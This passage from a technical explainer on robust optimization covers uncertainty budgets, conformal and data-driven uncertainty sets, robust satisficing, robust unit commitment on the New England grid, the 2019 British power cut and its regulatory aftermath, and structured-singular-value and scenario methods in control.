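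Bertsimas and Sim's formulas can lead a planner into this range. For 1,308 coefficients and a 1% probability of failure, their simple exponential bound gives a budget of about 110. A route with 40 segments then gets the same protection as from the box. *Robust combinatorial optimization with cost uncertainty* (Poss, 2013) avoids this by letting the budget depend on the plan. Errors on unused roads don't affect the route's cost, so n in the formula can be the number of segments on the route, which gives a budget of about 19 for 40 segments. The probability guarantee is the same and still requires independent errors. In Poss's tests on shortest paths and network design, this change reduced the protected cost by amounts ranging from less than 1% to 40%.

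A larger budget can also be useless when the uncertain numbers are the amounts of a resource. Dehghani Filabadi and Mahmoudzadeh (2019), in *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization*, study a power system that pays a high penalty for wasting wind power, which makes too much wind the worst case. Suppose two wind farms are each expected to produce 40 megawatts but may produce up to 20 more, and the network can absorb 100. A budget of 1 allows for up to 100 megawatts, all of which the network uses. Raising the budget to 2 allows for up to 120, but the network still uses 100, so the plan stays the same and only the calculated penalty rises. Dehghani Filabadi and Mahmoudzadeh therefore first find the range of wind power that can affect the plan, and then optimize for the worst case within that range.

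A planner who raises Γ for safety should therefore check whether the decision changes, because a larger Γ adds no protection if the decision stays the same.

### Covering data not yet seen

A planner can't guarantee anything about future outcomes without assuming some connection between them and past data. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, 2014) assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unknown distribution, and that the next outcome will come from the same distribution.

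One method starts by collecting all the distributions that a statistical test does not reject, given the data. At a confidence level of 90%, this collection contains the true distribution with a probability of at least 90%. The method then builds an uncertainty set large enough that any plan feasible for the whole set violates a constraint with a probability of at most ε under every distribution in the collection. The ε bound is therefore guaranteed unless the collection misses the true distribution, which happens with a probability of at most 10%.

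More data can justify a smaller uncertainty set. Suppose a planner wants a limit that daily demand exceeds on at most 10% of days. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a margin for the difference between recorded and true frequencies. With 1,000 days of data and 90% confidence, this margin is about 3.9 percentage points, so the planner can use a limit that demand exceeded on 61 of those days (6.1% plus 3.9% is 10%). With only 100 days, the margin is about 12 points, which is more than the 10% allowed. No limit based on the recorded frequencies is then good enough, and the planner has to protect against the highest demand that is physically possible. Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus show the same pattern in a larger example, where the set initially includes every possible value and shrinks as data accumulate. Some of their sets require independent coefficients, while others use joint records and can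 reflect correlations.

Conformal prediction uses the past errors of a forecast to build a set that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. The forecast can come from any model, even one that nobody can interpret.

Suppose a grocer forecasts daily milk demand and checks the forecasts on 19 days outside the training data. The errors, in crates and sorted by size, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16, 18, 19, 22 and 31. For 90% coverage, the grocer multiplies 19 + 1 by 0.9 to get 18, then takes the 18th smallest error, which is 22. If tomorrow's forecast is 200 crates, the uncertainty set runs from 178 to 222.

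This works because tomorrow's error and the 19 past errors form a group of 20. If tomorrow's error is equally likely to take any rank in that group, it exceeds the 18th smallest past error only when it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2 in 20. For n past errors, the rank to use is n + 1 times the desired coverage, rounded up. A coverage of 99% would require the 20th smallest of 19 errors, which does not exist, so the only set with this guarantee is one that includes every possible demand. The grocer needs at least 99 past errors to get a finite set with 99% coverage.

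The method assumes that the 20 errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This holds for independent draws from one distribution but fails if conditions change. If a new competitor opens nearby and the forecast errors double, an error will exceed 22 crates whenever it would previously have exceeded 11, as 8 of the 19 errors did. Coverage then drops from 90% to about 58%, and the grocer finds out only as the misses accumulate.

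Even under stable conditions, the 90% coverage is an average over all days. If one day in ten is a holiday, the set could cover 95% of ordinary days and only 45% of holidays. This matters if running out of stock does the most harm on holidays.

A planner could also use conformal prediction to choose Γ. For each past day, the planner divides each coefficient's error by the largest error its interval allows, then adds up the absolute values. Treating these totals like the grocer's errors gives a Γ that covers the next day's data with the chosen probability, provided each error stays within its interval. Errors within a day can be related in any way, because the method ranks only the daily totals.

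But coverage can require a much larger set than the decision needs. In the earlier example, five independent coefficients always take an extreme value, so the total is 5 every day and this method gives the full box. A budget of 2.5 was enough for 90% reliability. *Learning Decision-Focused Uncertainty Sets in Robust Optimization* (2023) therefore proposes choosing sets by how well the resulting decisions perform on average and in the worst case.

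Recent results for conformal sets are encouraging where the forecast is good. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, tested them on a knapsack problem in which the planner may load fractions of items. Conformal sets yielded 23% to 98% more value than two other data-driven robust methods, which group similar past cases, and nearly as much as trusting the forecast without any protection. In a study of an online grocer's inventory, conformal sets built around deep-learning forecasts made supply more reliable and reduced costs. Zhao and colleagues recommend improving the forecast first, because adding a second model to predict the size of the errors sometimes added noise and made results worse.

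Planners may have useful knowledge that is not in the data. During a flood, an emergency dispatcher may not know which roads are under water but may be fairly sure that every fast route has delays. Sturt uses such beliefs to remove cases from the uncertainty set, here those in which some route is still fast. Because the belief may be wrong or hard to quantify, Sturt calculates a plan's guarantee for every possible strength of the belief, including no belief at all. If the belief is wrong, the dispatcher still has the weaker guarantee for the original set.

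### Guarantees outside the set

A planner who cannot be sure of coverage can use the stricter robust counterpart mentioned earlier, which also limits violations outside the set. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2008) call it the *globalized robust counterpart* in *Selected topics in robust convex optimization*. Constraints must hold throughout a "normal range" of the data, and the violation outside that range may be at most a fixed multiple, called the *sensitivity*, of the distance from it.

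In the workshop, the plan for half tolerances made 17.8 units of A and 19.0 of B and earned 91.3. Its normal range for machine time ends at 2.2 hours per unit of A and 1.1 per unit of B. If the times rise to 2.4 and 1.2 hours, they exceed the range by a total of 0.3 hours, and the plan overruns its machine time by 5.5 hours. The sensitivity is 19.0, because each extra hour per unit of B adds 19.0 hours of work. An owner who wants a sensitivity of at most 18 can make no more than 18 units of either product. The best plan within that limit makes 18 of each and earns 90, which is 1.3 less. At the same times of 2.4 and 1.2 hours, it overruns by 4.8 hours.

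This guarantee suits constraints that the owner can break at a cost, for instance by paying for overtime. It is less useful for a cargo hold with a strict weight limit, where a small overload may be as unacceptable as a large one. *Globalized robust optimization for nonlinear uncertain inequalities* (Ben-Tal, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2017) extends the method to nonlinear constraints and controls the violations within a second, larger set.

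*Robust satisficing* does away with the set. In *Robust Satisficing* (2021), Long, Sim and Zhou ask the decision maker for an acceptable cost τ, which must be at least the lowest cost achievable under the nominal data. They then look for the plan with the smallest k such that

cost ≤ τ + k × (distance of the data from their nominal values)

for all possible data. The number k measures the plan's *fragility*, or how quickly the cost can rise above the target as the data move away from what the planner expected.

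One of their examples shows how this differs from a budget. Suppose ten towns may each need up to one truckload of supplies, and the nominal demand is zero. A truckload costs 1 if the planner orders it in advance and 2 as an emergency delivery. If the budget allows at most four towns to need a full truckload, the robust plan orders nothing in advance, because four emergency deliveries cost 8 and stocking all ten towns would cost 10. The plan is the same for every smaller budget, so raising Γ may again have no effect. With a target cost of 4, robust satisficing instead orders 0.4 truckloads for each town, and k is 1.2.

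| Towns that need a truckload | Cost of ordering nothing | Cost of ordering 0.4 for each town |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 16 |

The satisficing plan costs more while demand stays within the budget of four towns, and less once more than five towns need supplies. Its cost limit of 4 + 1.2 per truckload holds for any demand but doesn't guarantee that the plan will meet the target. If the data move far enough from their nominal values, or if k is large, the limit may be too high to be useful.

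In the general version, the recorded distribution replaces the nominal values, and the target applies to the expected cost. The distance between two distributions is the average distance that outcomes must move to turn one into the other. If the true distribution lies within r of the recorded one, the expected cost is at most τ + kr. For independent observations, the probability that the distance exceeds r falls exponentially as the record grows, but the formula for this probability contains constants that are hard to estimate. Long and colleagues say that practitioners therefore rarely use such formulas to choose the size of a set. They instead try several sizes on held-out data, which is difficult when the record is short.

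A target avoids this difficulty because a manager can choose it directly, for example by accepting a cost 5% above the best achievable on past data. In Long and colleagues' portfolio and inventory tests, satisficing outperformed robust optimization on new data. Sim and colleagues (2022), in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, also improved significantly on their benchmarks, particularly when data were limited.

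Zhao and colleagues prove that choosing a target is equivalent to choosing the size of a conformal set when only the objective is uncertain and certain convexity and duality conditions hold. Each coverage level then has a matching target that leads to the same decision, and k is the rate at which the guaranteed cost rises as the set grows. A manager who starts with a target can therefore find the coverage it implies, although that figure still depends on the data being exchangeable.

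## Electricity scheduling in New England and the British power cut of 2019

A grid operator has to balance supply and demand second by second, but many power stations take hours to start. The operator therefore decides a day ahead which stations to switch on, when it has only forecasts of demand and wind. Engineers call this decision *unit commitment*. During the day, the operator chooses how much each running station produces, which is called *dispatch*. Switching on too many stations wastes money, and switching on too few may force the operator to start expensive emergency units or cut customers off.

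Grid operators usually protect against forecast errors by planning for the forecast and keeping some spare capacity in reserve. Even a large enough reserve can fail if it is in the wrong place, because its power can't cross a line that is already fully loaded.

### Robust unit commitment

Bertsimas, Litvinov, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Security Constrained Unit Commitment Problem*, replaced the forecast with a budgeted uncertainty set. Each node, a point where the grid delivers power, has an interval of possible demand for every hour, and each hour has its own budget Γ. The model then solves

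min over x of { F(x) + max over d of [ min over p of c(p) ] }.

Here x is the list of stations to switch on and F(x) is the cost of switching them on. The demand d is the value in the set that is worst for that list, and p is the cheapest dispatch that meets this demand with the running stations and the available lines.

The budget is useful because the grid operator dispatches power after learning the demand, so one running station can serve whichever node needs it. The planner of the two depots, by contrast, had to stock both before knowing the demand. Suppose the forecast for each of ten towns is 100 megawatts (MW), and each may need up to 10 MW more. The box requires 1,100 MW of running capacity. A budget of 3 requires 1,030 MW, provided the lines can carry the extra power to any of the towns.

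### The test on the New England grid

ISO New England runs the grid of six US states, which has more than 350 power plants and over seven million customers. Bertsimas, Litvinov and colleagues used this grid to compare their model with the reserve method. They tried budgets from zero to the number of nodes and raised the reserve along with the budget, so that both methods became more cautious. They then simulated the dispatch for 1,000 sets of demands drawn from a normal distribution and 1,000 from a uniform one. They charged $5,000 per megawatt-hour for any shortage of energy or reserve and for any overloaded line, to represent the cost of emergency measures.

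With normally distributed demand, the robust plans had a lower average dispatch cost at every budget, by up to 2.7%, or $472,000 a day. Their advantage in total cost was smaller, at most 1.19%, because they generally kept more stations running. Small budgets performed best. When Bertsimas, Litvinov and colleagues chose budgets in proportion to the square root of the number of nodes, the saving in total cost ranged from 0.34% to 5.48%, or up to about $1.08 million a day.

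The robust plans also had much steadier costs. The standard deviation of the dispatch cost was 8 to 14 times higher under the reserve method, largely because of penalties. The robust plans incurred no penalties and stayed feasible even for simulated demands outside the uncertainty set. Smaller uncertainty budgets saved more money on average but left costs more variable.

The gap grew when demand at each node could differ from its forecast by 20%. At high budgets the system did not have enough reserve capacity to meet the reserve method's requirements, and that method's average dispatch cost rose as high as $57 million a day, compared with $17–19 million for the robust plans. At budgets where the reserve method still worked reasonably well, the robust plans saved up to 9.8% of total cost.

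Robustness thus had a negative price on average, but this result depends on the penalty. In the tests with 20% variation, penalties made up 5% to 14% of the reserve method's dispatch cost even at the budgets where it worked reasonably well. If emergency power cost much less than $5,000, the savings would shrink. The simulations also drew each node's demand independently, which favours a square-root budget. They did not include events such as cold spells, which raise demand at most nodes together. Bertsimas, Litvinov and colleagues suggest modelling such correlated demand through common factors, as Bertsimas and Sim had done.

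Another weakness of the two-stage model is that it assumes the operator chooses the dispatch for the whole day after seeing the whole day's demand, but real operators see only the hours that have passed. Lorca, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Multistage Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Unit Commitment Problem*, give an example in which this matters. Two towns each have a power station producing 12 units. A station can change its output by at most 1 unit an hour, and the line between the towns can carry at most 1 unit. In the first hour each town needs 12 units. In the second hour they need 25 in total, and either town may need anything from 10 to 15.

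If town A is going to need 15, its station must produce at least 14 in the second hour, and so at least 13 in the first. The same holds for town B. An operator who knew in advance which town would need 15 could prepare for it, so the two-stage model accepts the schedule. A real operator doesn't know, and would need both stations to produce at least 13 in the first hour, which makes at least 26 when total output has to be 24.

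This two-stage schedule can fail even if demand stays within the uncertainty set, because its guarantee assumes that the operator knows future demand. Lorca and colleagues instead make each hour's dispatch a linear function of the demand observed so far. In their simulations, this cost less and was more reliable than the two-stage model.

### Do-Not-Exceed limits

Bertsimas, Litvinov and colleagues designed their model for a check that the operator runs after the day-ahead market closes, to see whether it needs to run more power stations. But Gordon van Welie, the chief executive of ISO New England, said the operator was putting the method into practice in the real-time dispatch of wind power, through the Do-Not-Exceed project. He expected the project to start with wind farms in mid-2016 and to include weather-dependent hydropower a year later. He did not announce any plan to use robust optimization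 for day-ahead commitment.

A Do-Not-Exceed limit is the highest output that a wind farm may reach without endangering the grid, and the farm can produce any amount up to it. Robust optimization usually starts with a chosen uncertainty set, but here the operator calculates how large a range of wind power the grid can withstand and sets the top of that range as the limit. Whether output stays within the upper bound then depends on wind farms obeying an instruction, which is easier to ensure than an accurate forecast.

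### A budget of one

Bertsimas, Litvinov and colleagues left breakdowns out of their uncertainty set and covered them with a basic reserve. The traditional rule for breakdowns, *N−1*, requires a grid with N large components to keep working after losing any one of them. This is a budget of uncertainty with Γ = 1, applied to failures instead of measurement errors. For power stations, it requires enough reserve to replace the largest one, or the two largest if the budget is raised to two (N−2).

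Britain's version is a list of "secured events" in the Security and Quality of Supply Standard. If any event on the list would cause an unacceptable outcome, the operator must change how the grid is running before the event happens. Bell (2026) notes in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* that engineers usually assume the risk from all other events is small without examining it.

Each entry on the list is an event that can disable several components, as when a fault affects both circuits of a double power line. The standard therefore already allows for some shared causes. It also lets the operator spend more on protection in bad weather, when, as Bell points out, faults on an overhead line can be 1,000 or even 10,000 times as frequent as in normal weather.

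### The power cut of 9 August 2019

The British grid runs at a frequency of about 50 hertz (Hz). When generation falls short of demand, the frequency drops, and reserves have to make up the difference within seconds. On the afternoon of 9 August 2019, the largest single loss the operator had to prepare for was 969 MW, the output of a group of generators near Saltend. The operator held enough reserve for a loss of 1,000 MW.

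At 16:52:33, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Protective equipment cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds, as it routinely does. The table follows the sequence of events in the energy regulator Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) and uses the lower estimate where the report gives a range.

| Time after the lightning | What stopped supplying power | Loss (MW) | Running total (MW) |
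|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 second | Small local generators, reacting to the disturbance in voltage | 150 | 150 |
| | Most of the Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm | 737 | 887 |
| | The steam turbine at Little Barford power station | 244 | 1,131 |
| | More small generators, reacting to the rapid fall in frequency | 350 | 1,481 |
| Over a further 30 seconds | Unidentified changes in supply or demand | 100 | 1,581 |
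| About 1 minute | A gas turbine at Little Barford | 210 | 1,791 |
| | More small generators, probably reacting to a frequency of 49 Hz | 200 | 1,991 |

The reserves halted the fall at 49.1 Hz after 25 seconds, and the frequency had recovered to 49.2 Hz when the gas turbine shut down. With the reserves already in use, the frequency then dropped below 48.8 Hz, triggering automatic equipment that disconnected about 1.15 million customers. National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), the grid operator's own account, gives a total loss of 1,878 MW. That figure leaves out the unidentified 100 MW and the last 200 MW in the table, but includes a second gas turbine, which staff at Little Barford shut down after the disconnection.

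The operator called the combined failure of the wind farm and the power station "extremely rare and unexpected". Nearly all the losses can be traced to the lightning, which made them more likely to happen together than if they had been independent. The voltage disturbance made the wind farm's control system unstable, and the manufacturer had already proposed a software update for problems with that system at higher output. At Little Barford, the three speed sensors on the steam turbine gave conflicting readings. Ofgem could not establish why, but its preliminary view was that the line fault was responsible. Steam pressure then built up and led to the loss of both gas turbines.

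The small generators were linked in a different way, by their safety settings. Each had a device that disconnects it when the frequency changes too quickly, so that it does not keep feeding a local network cut off from the rest of the grid. Many of these devices had the same trigger, 0.125 Hz per second. The first losses made the frequency change faster than that, which disconnected hundreds of megawatts more. Over the whole event, small generators accounted for at least 1,300 MW of the losses, possibly more than the large power stations.

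The standard did not require the operator to withstand the near-simultaneous loss of two large generators, and Ofgem found no breach by the operator that caused the power cut. But Ofgem identified a single event that could have had a similar result. A fault on both circuits of one line near Saltend would have disconnected the 969 MW group and enough small generators to raise the total loss to at least 1,600 MW. The operator knew about this risk but did not think the standard obliged it to count the small generators. Its budget of one fault included their loss only in periods of higher risk, such as bad weather, or when covering it was economic.

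Even the protection against a 1,000 MW loss was weaker than it appeared. Generators and batteries contracted to respond within 10 seconds delivered 17% less than they should have. Ofgem did not think full delivery would have prevented the power cut, but the operator had assumed the reserves would work when it calculated how to cover a single loss.

### Disconnecting customers to save the grid

Britain has a second defence for losses larger than the reserve, called Low Frequency Demand Disconnection, which has eight stages. The first disconnects about 5% of demand when the frequency falls to 48.8 Hz, and later stages disconnect more at lower frequencies, up to 60% in England and Wales. The equipment responds to the frequency itself, so it needs no list of possible failures and can work when nobody foresaw the cause. Like the globalized robust counterpart, it limits the damage when events fall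 outside the uncertainty set, but it does so by cutting off some customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing.

On 9 August only the first stage operated. The frequency was back above 48.8 Hz within 200 milliseconds and reached 50 Hz within five minutes. All customers had power again within 45 minutes. Much of the disruption came from equipment outside the electricity industry. On one railway, 29 trains shut down because their own protection systems reacted to a frequency below 49 Hz, and 22 of them stayed locked until a technician could reset them.

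The first stage nevertheless relieved the grid much less than its designers intended. It cut off 892 MW of demand, about 4% of the total, but demand on the transmission grid fell by only 350 MW. Around 550 MW of small generators were lost at the same time, and Ofgem suspected that disconnecting whole neighbourhoods had disconnected many of the generators in them. Some of the generators cut off were supplying reserve power.

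The second defence therefore had the same weakness as the first, since both depended on how small generators would behave. In his 2026 review, Bell questioned whether the scheme as currently set up could still prevent a collapse on a grid with many such generators and fewer heavy spinning machines. The energy stored in those machines, known as inertia, slows the fall in frequency and gives other defences time to act.

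### What a larger budget would cost

Ofgem asked the operator, National Grid ESO, to review the standard, including the costs and benefits of holding reserves against simultaneous losses. In response, the operator's *Final Modification Report GSR027* (2020) proposed weighing the cost of protection against the risk it removes. Since 2021 the operator has had to publish this comparison in a regular report for Ofgem to approve.

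The first comparison covered only single events and any small generators they would cause to disconnect. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2021) records that, on that basis, the operator expected the frequency to fall below 48.8 Hz once in 270 years. Ofgem asked it to include simultaneous losses, and the following year's estimate was once in 28 years. The estimate changed because the earlier one had left out the kind of event that caused the 2019 power cut.

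The operator then calculated how much a larger budget would cost. Its existing measures covered 74% of the simultaneous losses it considered, in which two large units fail at the same instant. Covering the rest would add £370 million a year to the existing policy's cost of about £330 million. The operator found only three simultaneous losses in 30 years that its measures would not have covered. It judged the extra protection poor value, and Ofgem approved that conclusion in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2022).

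If such an event happened once every ten years, the extra protection would cost £3.7 billion per event. If each event cut off as many customers as in 2019, that would be over £3,000 per customer to avoid an interruption of at most 45 minutes. Three events in 30 years are a small sample, but the operator calculated that they would have to happen every two and a half years for this protection to be as good value as a measure it had already rejected. At that rate, there would be 12 events in 30 years on average, and the chance of seeing three or fewer would be about 0.2%.

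The calculation is also less secure because it relies on the record of a grid that had more inertia and fewer small generators than today's. It also values each event as a brief, partial power cut, which is reasonable only if automatic disconnection keeps working. The operator could not say whether an intermediate level of protection would be better value, because there were too many combinations of losses to assess fully.

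The operator, now called NESO, has since moved towards such an intermediate level. It proposed buying another 200 MW of fast response, which batteries can provide, to cover some simultaneous losses. It estimated that this would reduce drops in frequency below 49.2 Hz from once in 7.3 years to once in 23 years. It also proposed lowering the minimum inertia by 15%, which would save up to £96 million a year.

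Ofgem refused the proposal in December 2025 and asked for clearer evidence. Bell's review had broadly supported lower inertia but found that the operator had not explained its simulations and probabilities well enough for others to be confident in them. After a supplementary report, Ofgem approved the plan in May 2026 in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026). The plan still does not cover every simultaneous loss. NESO estimated that full cover would double its spending on fast response and require more capacity than the market could supply.

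## Structured uncertainty in feedback control

The British grid operator did not protect against some possible simultaneous losses because doing so was expensive. Control engineers can sometimes shrink an uncertainty set without excluding any possible error, because they know where in a system the errors arise.

### The small-gain test

A feedback loop returns part of a system's output to its input. For example, a microphone near its own loudspeaker picks up some of the loudspeaker's sound, and the amplifier plays it again. If the sound returns louder after each trip, it grows into a howl. A loop is *unstable* if disturbances grow like this and *stable* if they die away.

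Suppose the amplifier multiplies the signal by 10, and a fraction δ of the loudspeaker's output returns to the microphone. Nobody knows δ exactly, because it depends on the furniture and where people stand. Each trip round the loop multiplies the signal by 10δ, so the sound dies away if δ is smaller than 0.1. This is the *small-gain test*, under which a loop is stable if the amplification of its known part times the greatest possible amplification of its unknown part is less than 1.

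The room also delays the sound. For a tone of a given frequency, engineers describe both effects with one complex number δ, whose size is the amplification and whose angle is the shift in the timing of the wave. The test ignores the angle. If the angle could be anything, this doesn't make the test stricter than necessary, because a δ of size 0.1 with the right angle returns the sound exactly in step and keeps it going. Amplification varies with frequency, so the engineer has to repeat the test at each frequency.

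In a system with several signals, a matrix M describes the known part and a matrix Δ the unknown part:

- u = Mv
- v = Δu

The amplification of a matrix is its *largest singular value*, the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector of signals. The loop can sustain a signal without outside input exactly when the matrix I − MΔ has no inverse. If the largest singular value of M is 10, this cannot happen for any Δ whose largest singular value is below 0.1.

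### Two rooms and a wall

Now suppose an audio link connects two rooms, each with a microphone and a loudspeaker. The people in room 2 speak quietly, so the link plays their sound in room 1 at ten times its strength. It plays the sound from room 1 in room 2 at a tenth of its strength. With u for the loudspeaker signals and v for the microphone signals, the known part is

M = [[0, 10], [0.1, 0]].

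The largest singular value of M is 10, so the small-gain test again guarantees stability only for unknowns smaller than 0.1. The test must allow for any matrix Δ of that size, including one in which the loudspeaker in room 1 reaches the microphone in room 2. If a tenth of the sound leaked that way, the link would amplify it tenfold and return it to the same loudspeaker at its original strength.

But a soundproof wall separates the rooms, so each microphone picks up only the loudspeaker in its own room. The unknown part is then the diagonal matrix Δ = diag(δ₁, δ₂). A sound that starts in room 1 passes through both rooms before it returns, which multiplies it by 0.1 × δ₂ × 10 × δ₁ = δ₁δ₂. The loop can sustain a signal only if δ₁δ₂ = 1, which is impossible if both unknowns are smaller than 1. Knowing about the wall therefore raises the tolerated size from 0.1 to 1.

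A change of units proves the same result in a way that also works for larger systems. Suppose the engineer measures both signals in room 1 in units ten times as large. The matrix D = diag(0.1, 1) describes this change, and M becomes

DMD⁻¹ = [[0, 1], [1, 0]].

The largest singular value is now 1, so the ordinary small-gain test guarantees stability for all unknowns smaller than 1. Changing the units cannot affect whether a room howls, and it leaves δ₁ and δ₂ unchanged because each is a ratio of two signals in the same room.

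The structured test allows users a louder link. If each room might return up to half of its loudspeaker's sound, an engineer using the unstructured test would have to cut the amplification from 10 to less than 2. With the structured test, the engineer can keep it at 10, because the round trip multiplies the sound by at most 0.25.

### Doyle's structured singular value

In the late 1970s, engineers commonly applied the small-gain test to systems with several signals and placed no restriction on Δ except its size. This was too crude for many applications, as Packard and Doyle recall in *The Complex Structured Singular Value* (1993). Doyle (1982), in *Analysis of feedback systems with structured uncertainties*, set out a general method for unknowns in separate places, and Safonov developed the idea independently. The method uses the *structured singular value*, μ:

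μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ with the given structure for which I − MΔ has no inverse).

If no such Δ exists, μ is 0. If Δ is unrestricted, μ equals the largest singular value, which is 10 for the audio link. For the two separate rooms, μ is 1.

Stability is rarely the only requirement. An aircraft that eventually settles after a gust may still shake its passengers too much. *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty* (Doyle, Wall and Stein, 1982) uses μ to measure performance as well. The engineer adds a fictitious unknown that feeds the error back in as a disturbance. The system meets its performance target for every allowed Δ exactly when the enlarged loop is stable, so one calculation checks both stability and performance.

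Like the box in a linear program, this method lets every unknown take its worst value at once. The guarantee therefore holds even if a shared cause makes both rooms echo badly, whereas one based on a small budget Γ and independent errors could fail. The engineer assumes only that the unknowns act in separate places. If somebody opens a door between the rooms and a tenth of the sound from loudspeaker 1 reaches microphone 2, the link can howl even if neither room has any echo. The proof for separate rooms would still be valid, but it would no longer apply to the real system.

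### The gap between the bounds

Computing μ exactly is NP-hard, so engineers calculate an upper and a lower bound. They get the upper bound by choosing the change of units D that minimizes the largest singular value of DMD⁻¹, a convex problem that software can solve efficiently. For the lower bound, they search for a specific Δ that makes the loop unstable. As *Structured Input-Output Modeling and Robust Stability Analysis of Compressible Flows* (2024) explains, the upper bound can prove stability and the lower bound can prove instability. If neither bound proves either one, the engineer has to treat the system as unsafe.

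The upper bound equals μ for up to three separate unknowns of the kind in the audio link. *Five-Full-Block Structured Singular Values of Real Matrices Equal Their Upper Bounds* (2020) extends this to five when every entry of M is real. With four unknowns and a complex M, the bound can exceed μ. In Packard and Doyle's example, the bound is 1 but μ is about 0.873, so the bound guarantees stability only for unknowns smaller than 1, although the loop would remain stable up to about 1.15.

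The gap can be larger if the same unknown appears in several places. In another of Packard and Doyle's examples, the upper bound is about 2.4 times μ, so the engineer can guarantee at most about 41% of the uncertainty the system actually tolerates. Ball, Groenewald and ter Horst (2014) note in *Bounded Real Lemma and structured singular value versus diagonal scaling* that the gap has no general limit.

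In practice the bounds are often close. Engineers at Honeywell found in early calculations that the bounds usually agreed within a few percent. *Structured Singular Value of a Repeated Complex Full-Block Uncertainty* (2022) reports average gaps of 0.46% and 3.8% for two descriptions of the same application, with one gap of 7.09%.

Part of the gap may also reflect a broader guarantee that is useful. Ball and colleagues explain that the upper bound is exact for a wider set of unknowns, which can include parts that change over time or respond nonlinearly. If people walk about while the audio link is on, the engineer may want this broader guarantee anyway.

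Unknown physical constants are harder to handle. A spring's stiffness is a real number, and an engineer who treats it as complex allows for timing shifts that no spring could produce. Restricting the unknowns to real numbers removes this conservatism but makes μ even harder to compute. Fu proves in *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable* that no fast algorithm can estimate this real μ within any guaranteed factor, however large, unless P = NP, which few researchers expect. For complex unknowns, by contrast, the upper bound exceeds μ by at most a factor proportional to the size of the matrix. Packard and Doyle note that μ for purely real unknowns can jump after a tiny change in M, so the calculated margin may be misleading if the model is slightly wrong.

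These results concern a controller that already exists. Designing one is harder because the engineer has to choose the controller and the units D together, and the joint problem is not convex. Packard and Doyle describe a case in which the suitable choices of D form two separate narrow regions, so a search that starts near one may never find the other.

Software also introduces a small risk. *dkpy* (2025), a Python package for robust control, evaluates the upper bound on a grid of frequencies, so an unsafe system can pass the check if the bound has a narrow peak between two grid points. *Data-Driven Estimation of Structured Singular Values* (2025) proposes a method that needs no model of the known part, but its lower bound can only show that a system is unsafe. *Synthesis of constrained robust feedback policies and model predictive control* (Gramlich, Scherer and colleagues, 2023) applies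 tools from this field to controllers that must respect constraints and re-plan at every step.

### Accepting a small fraction of failures

If the structured test is still too conservative, or the problem too hard to solve, an engineer can use probabilistic methods, which allow the controller to fail in a small fraction of the possible cases.

Structure excludes only matrices Δ that cannot occur, such as those ruled out by the wall between the rooms, so the engineer loses no protection by ignoring them. A probabilistic method leaves some possible cases unprotected because they are few or unlikely. A budget of uncertainty can be justified either way. If only two parts of a machine can break, a budget of two excludes no possible case. Bertsimas and Sim's budgets for independent errors instead accept a small probability of failure.

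Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The scenario approach to robust control design*, turned this idea into a practical method with a guarantee. The engineer draws N cases at random from the uncertainty set and finds the best design that works for all of them. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a sufficient number of cases:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

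Here d is the number of quantities the engineer can choose, and ε is the largest acceptable fraction of failing cases. The parameter β is an upper bound on the probability that an unrepresentative sample produces a design that fails more often than ε allows.

For ε = 0.01, β = one in a million and d = 10, the formula gives 200 × (13.82 + 10), or 4,764 cases. Reducing β to one in a trillion raises this only to 7,527, because β appears inside a logarithm. Reducing ε to 0.001 instead raises it to 47,632. The number of cases does not depend on the number of uncertain quantities, so a system with a thousand unknowns needs as many cases as a system with two.

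The proof requires a convex problem. In a convex problem with 10 quantities to choose, at most 10 of the sampled cases determine the best design, and the engineer could delete the others without changing it. Suppose a new case joins the 4,764. Each of the 4,765 cases is equally likely to be the new one, and the new case can make the design fail only if it is among the 10 or fewer that determine the best design for the whole group. The probability of failure is therefore at most 10 in 4,765, or 0.21%, on average over all samples. Similar reasoning gave the grocer 90% coverage from 19 past errors. The 1% limit is higher because it has to hold for almost every sample, not only on average. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended scenario guarantees to decisions that are not convex.

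Campi and colleagues tested the method on a device that cancels measured noise. The engineer chooses two settings and a limit on the remaining noise, so d is 3. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula required 5,206 cases. The resulting scenario design kept the output variance below 1.16 for at least 99% of the possible systems. When every parameter had its nominal value, the nominal design removed the noise completely, while the scenario design left a variance of about 0.12. For other systems in the set, the nominal design left a variance above 1.16.

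### How much a small risk buys

A system's *robustness margin* is the largest uncertainty that it tolerates in every case. Its *probabilistic robustness margin* is the largest uncertainty for which the fraction or probability of failing cases stays below an accepted level.

In the audio link, accepting a 1% risk raises the limit far less than knowing that a wall separates the rooms. Knowing about the wall raised the limit tenfold, but accepting the risk raises it only from 1 to about 1.08 if the sizes of δ₁ and δ₂ are independent and every size up to the limit is equally likely.

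The gain can be much greater when many independent errors add up. With Bertsimas and Sim's budget of 33.9 for 200 equal deviations, a planner who accepts a 1% risk can use the same reserve to tolerate errors almost six times as large as full protection would allow.

A probability of failure also requires a distribution. Campi and colleagues say that the distribution may describe how likely the cases are, or only how much importance the engineer gives to each. In the second case, a failing fraction of 1% does not mean a 1% chance of failure. Some methods require less knowledge of the distribution. *Probabilistic robustness* (Zhang, Lagoa and Barmish, 1998) calculates a risk-adjusted margin using only mild assumptions about symmetry and how the likelihood of an error changes with its size. *Probabilistic Enhancement of Classical Robustness Margins* extends such risk estimates to some asymmetric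 distributions.

### Rare failures and cases outside the set

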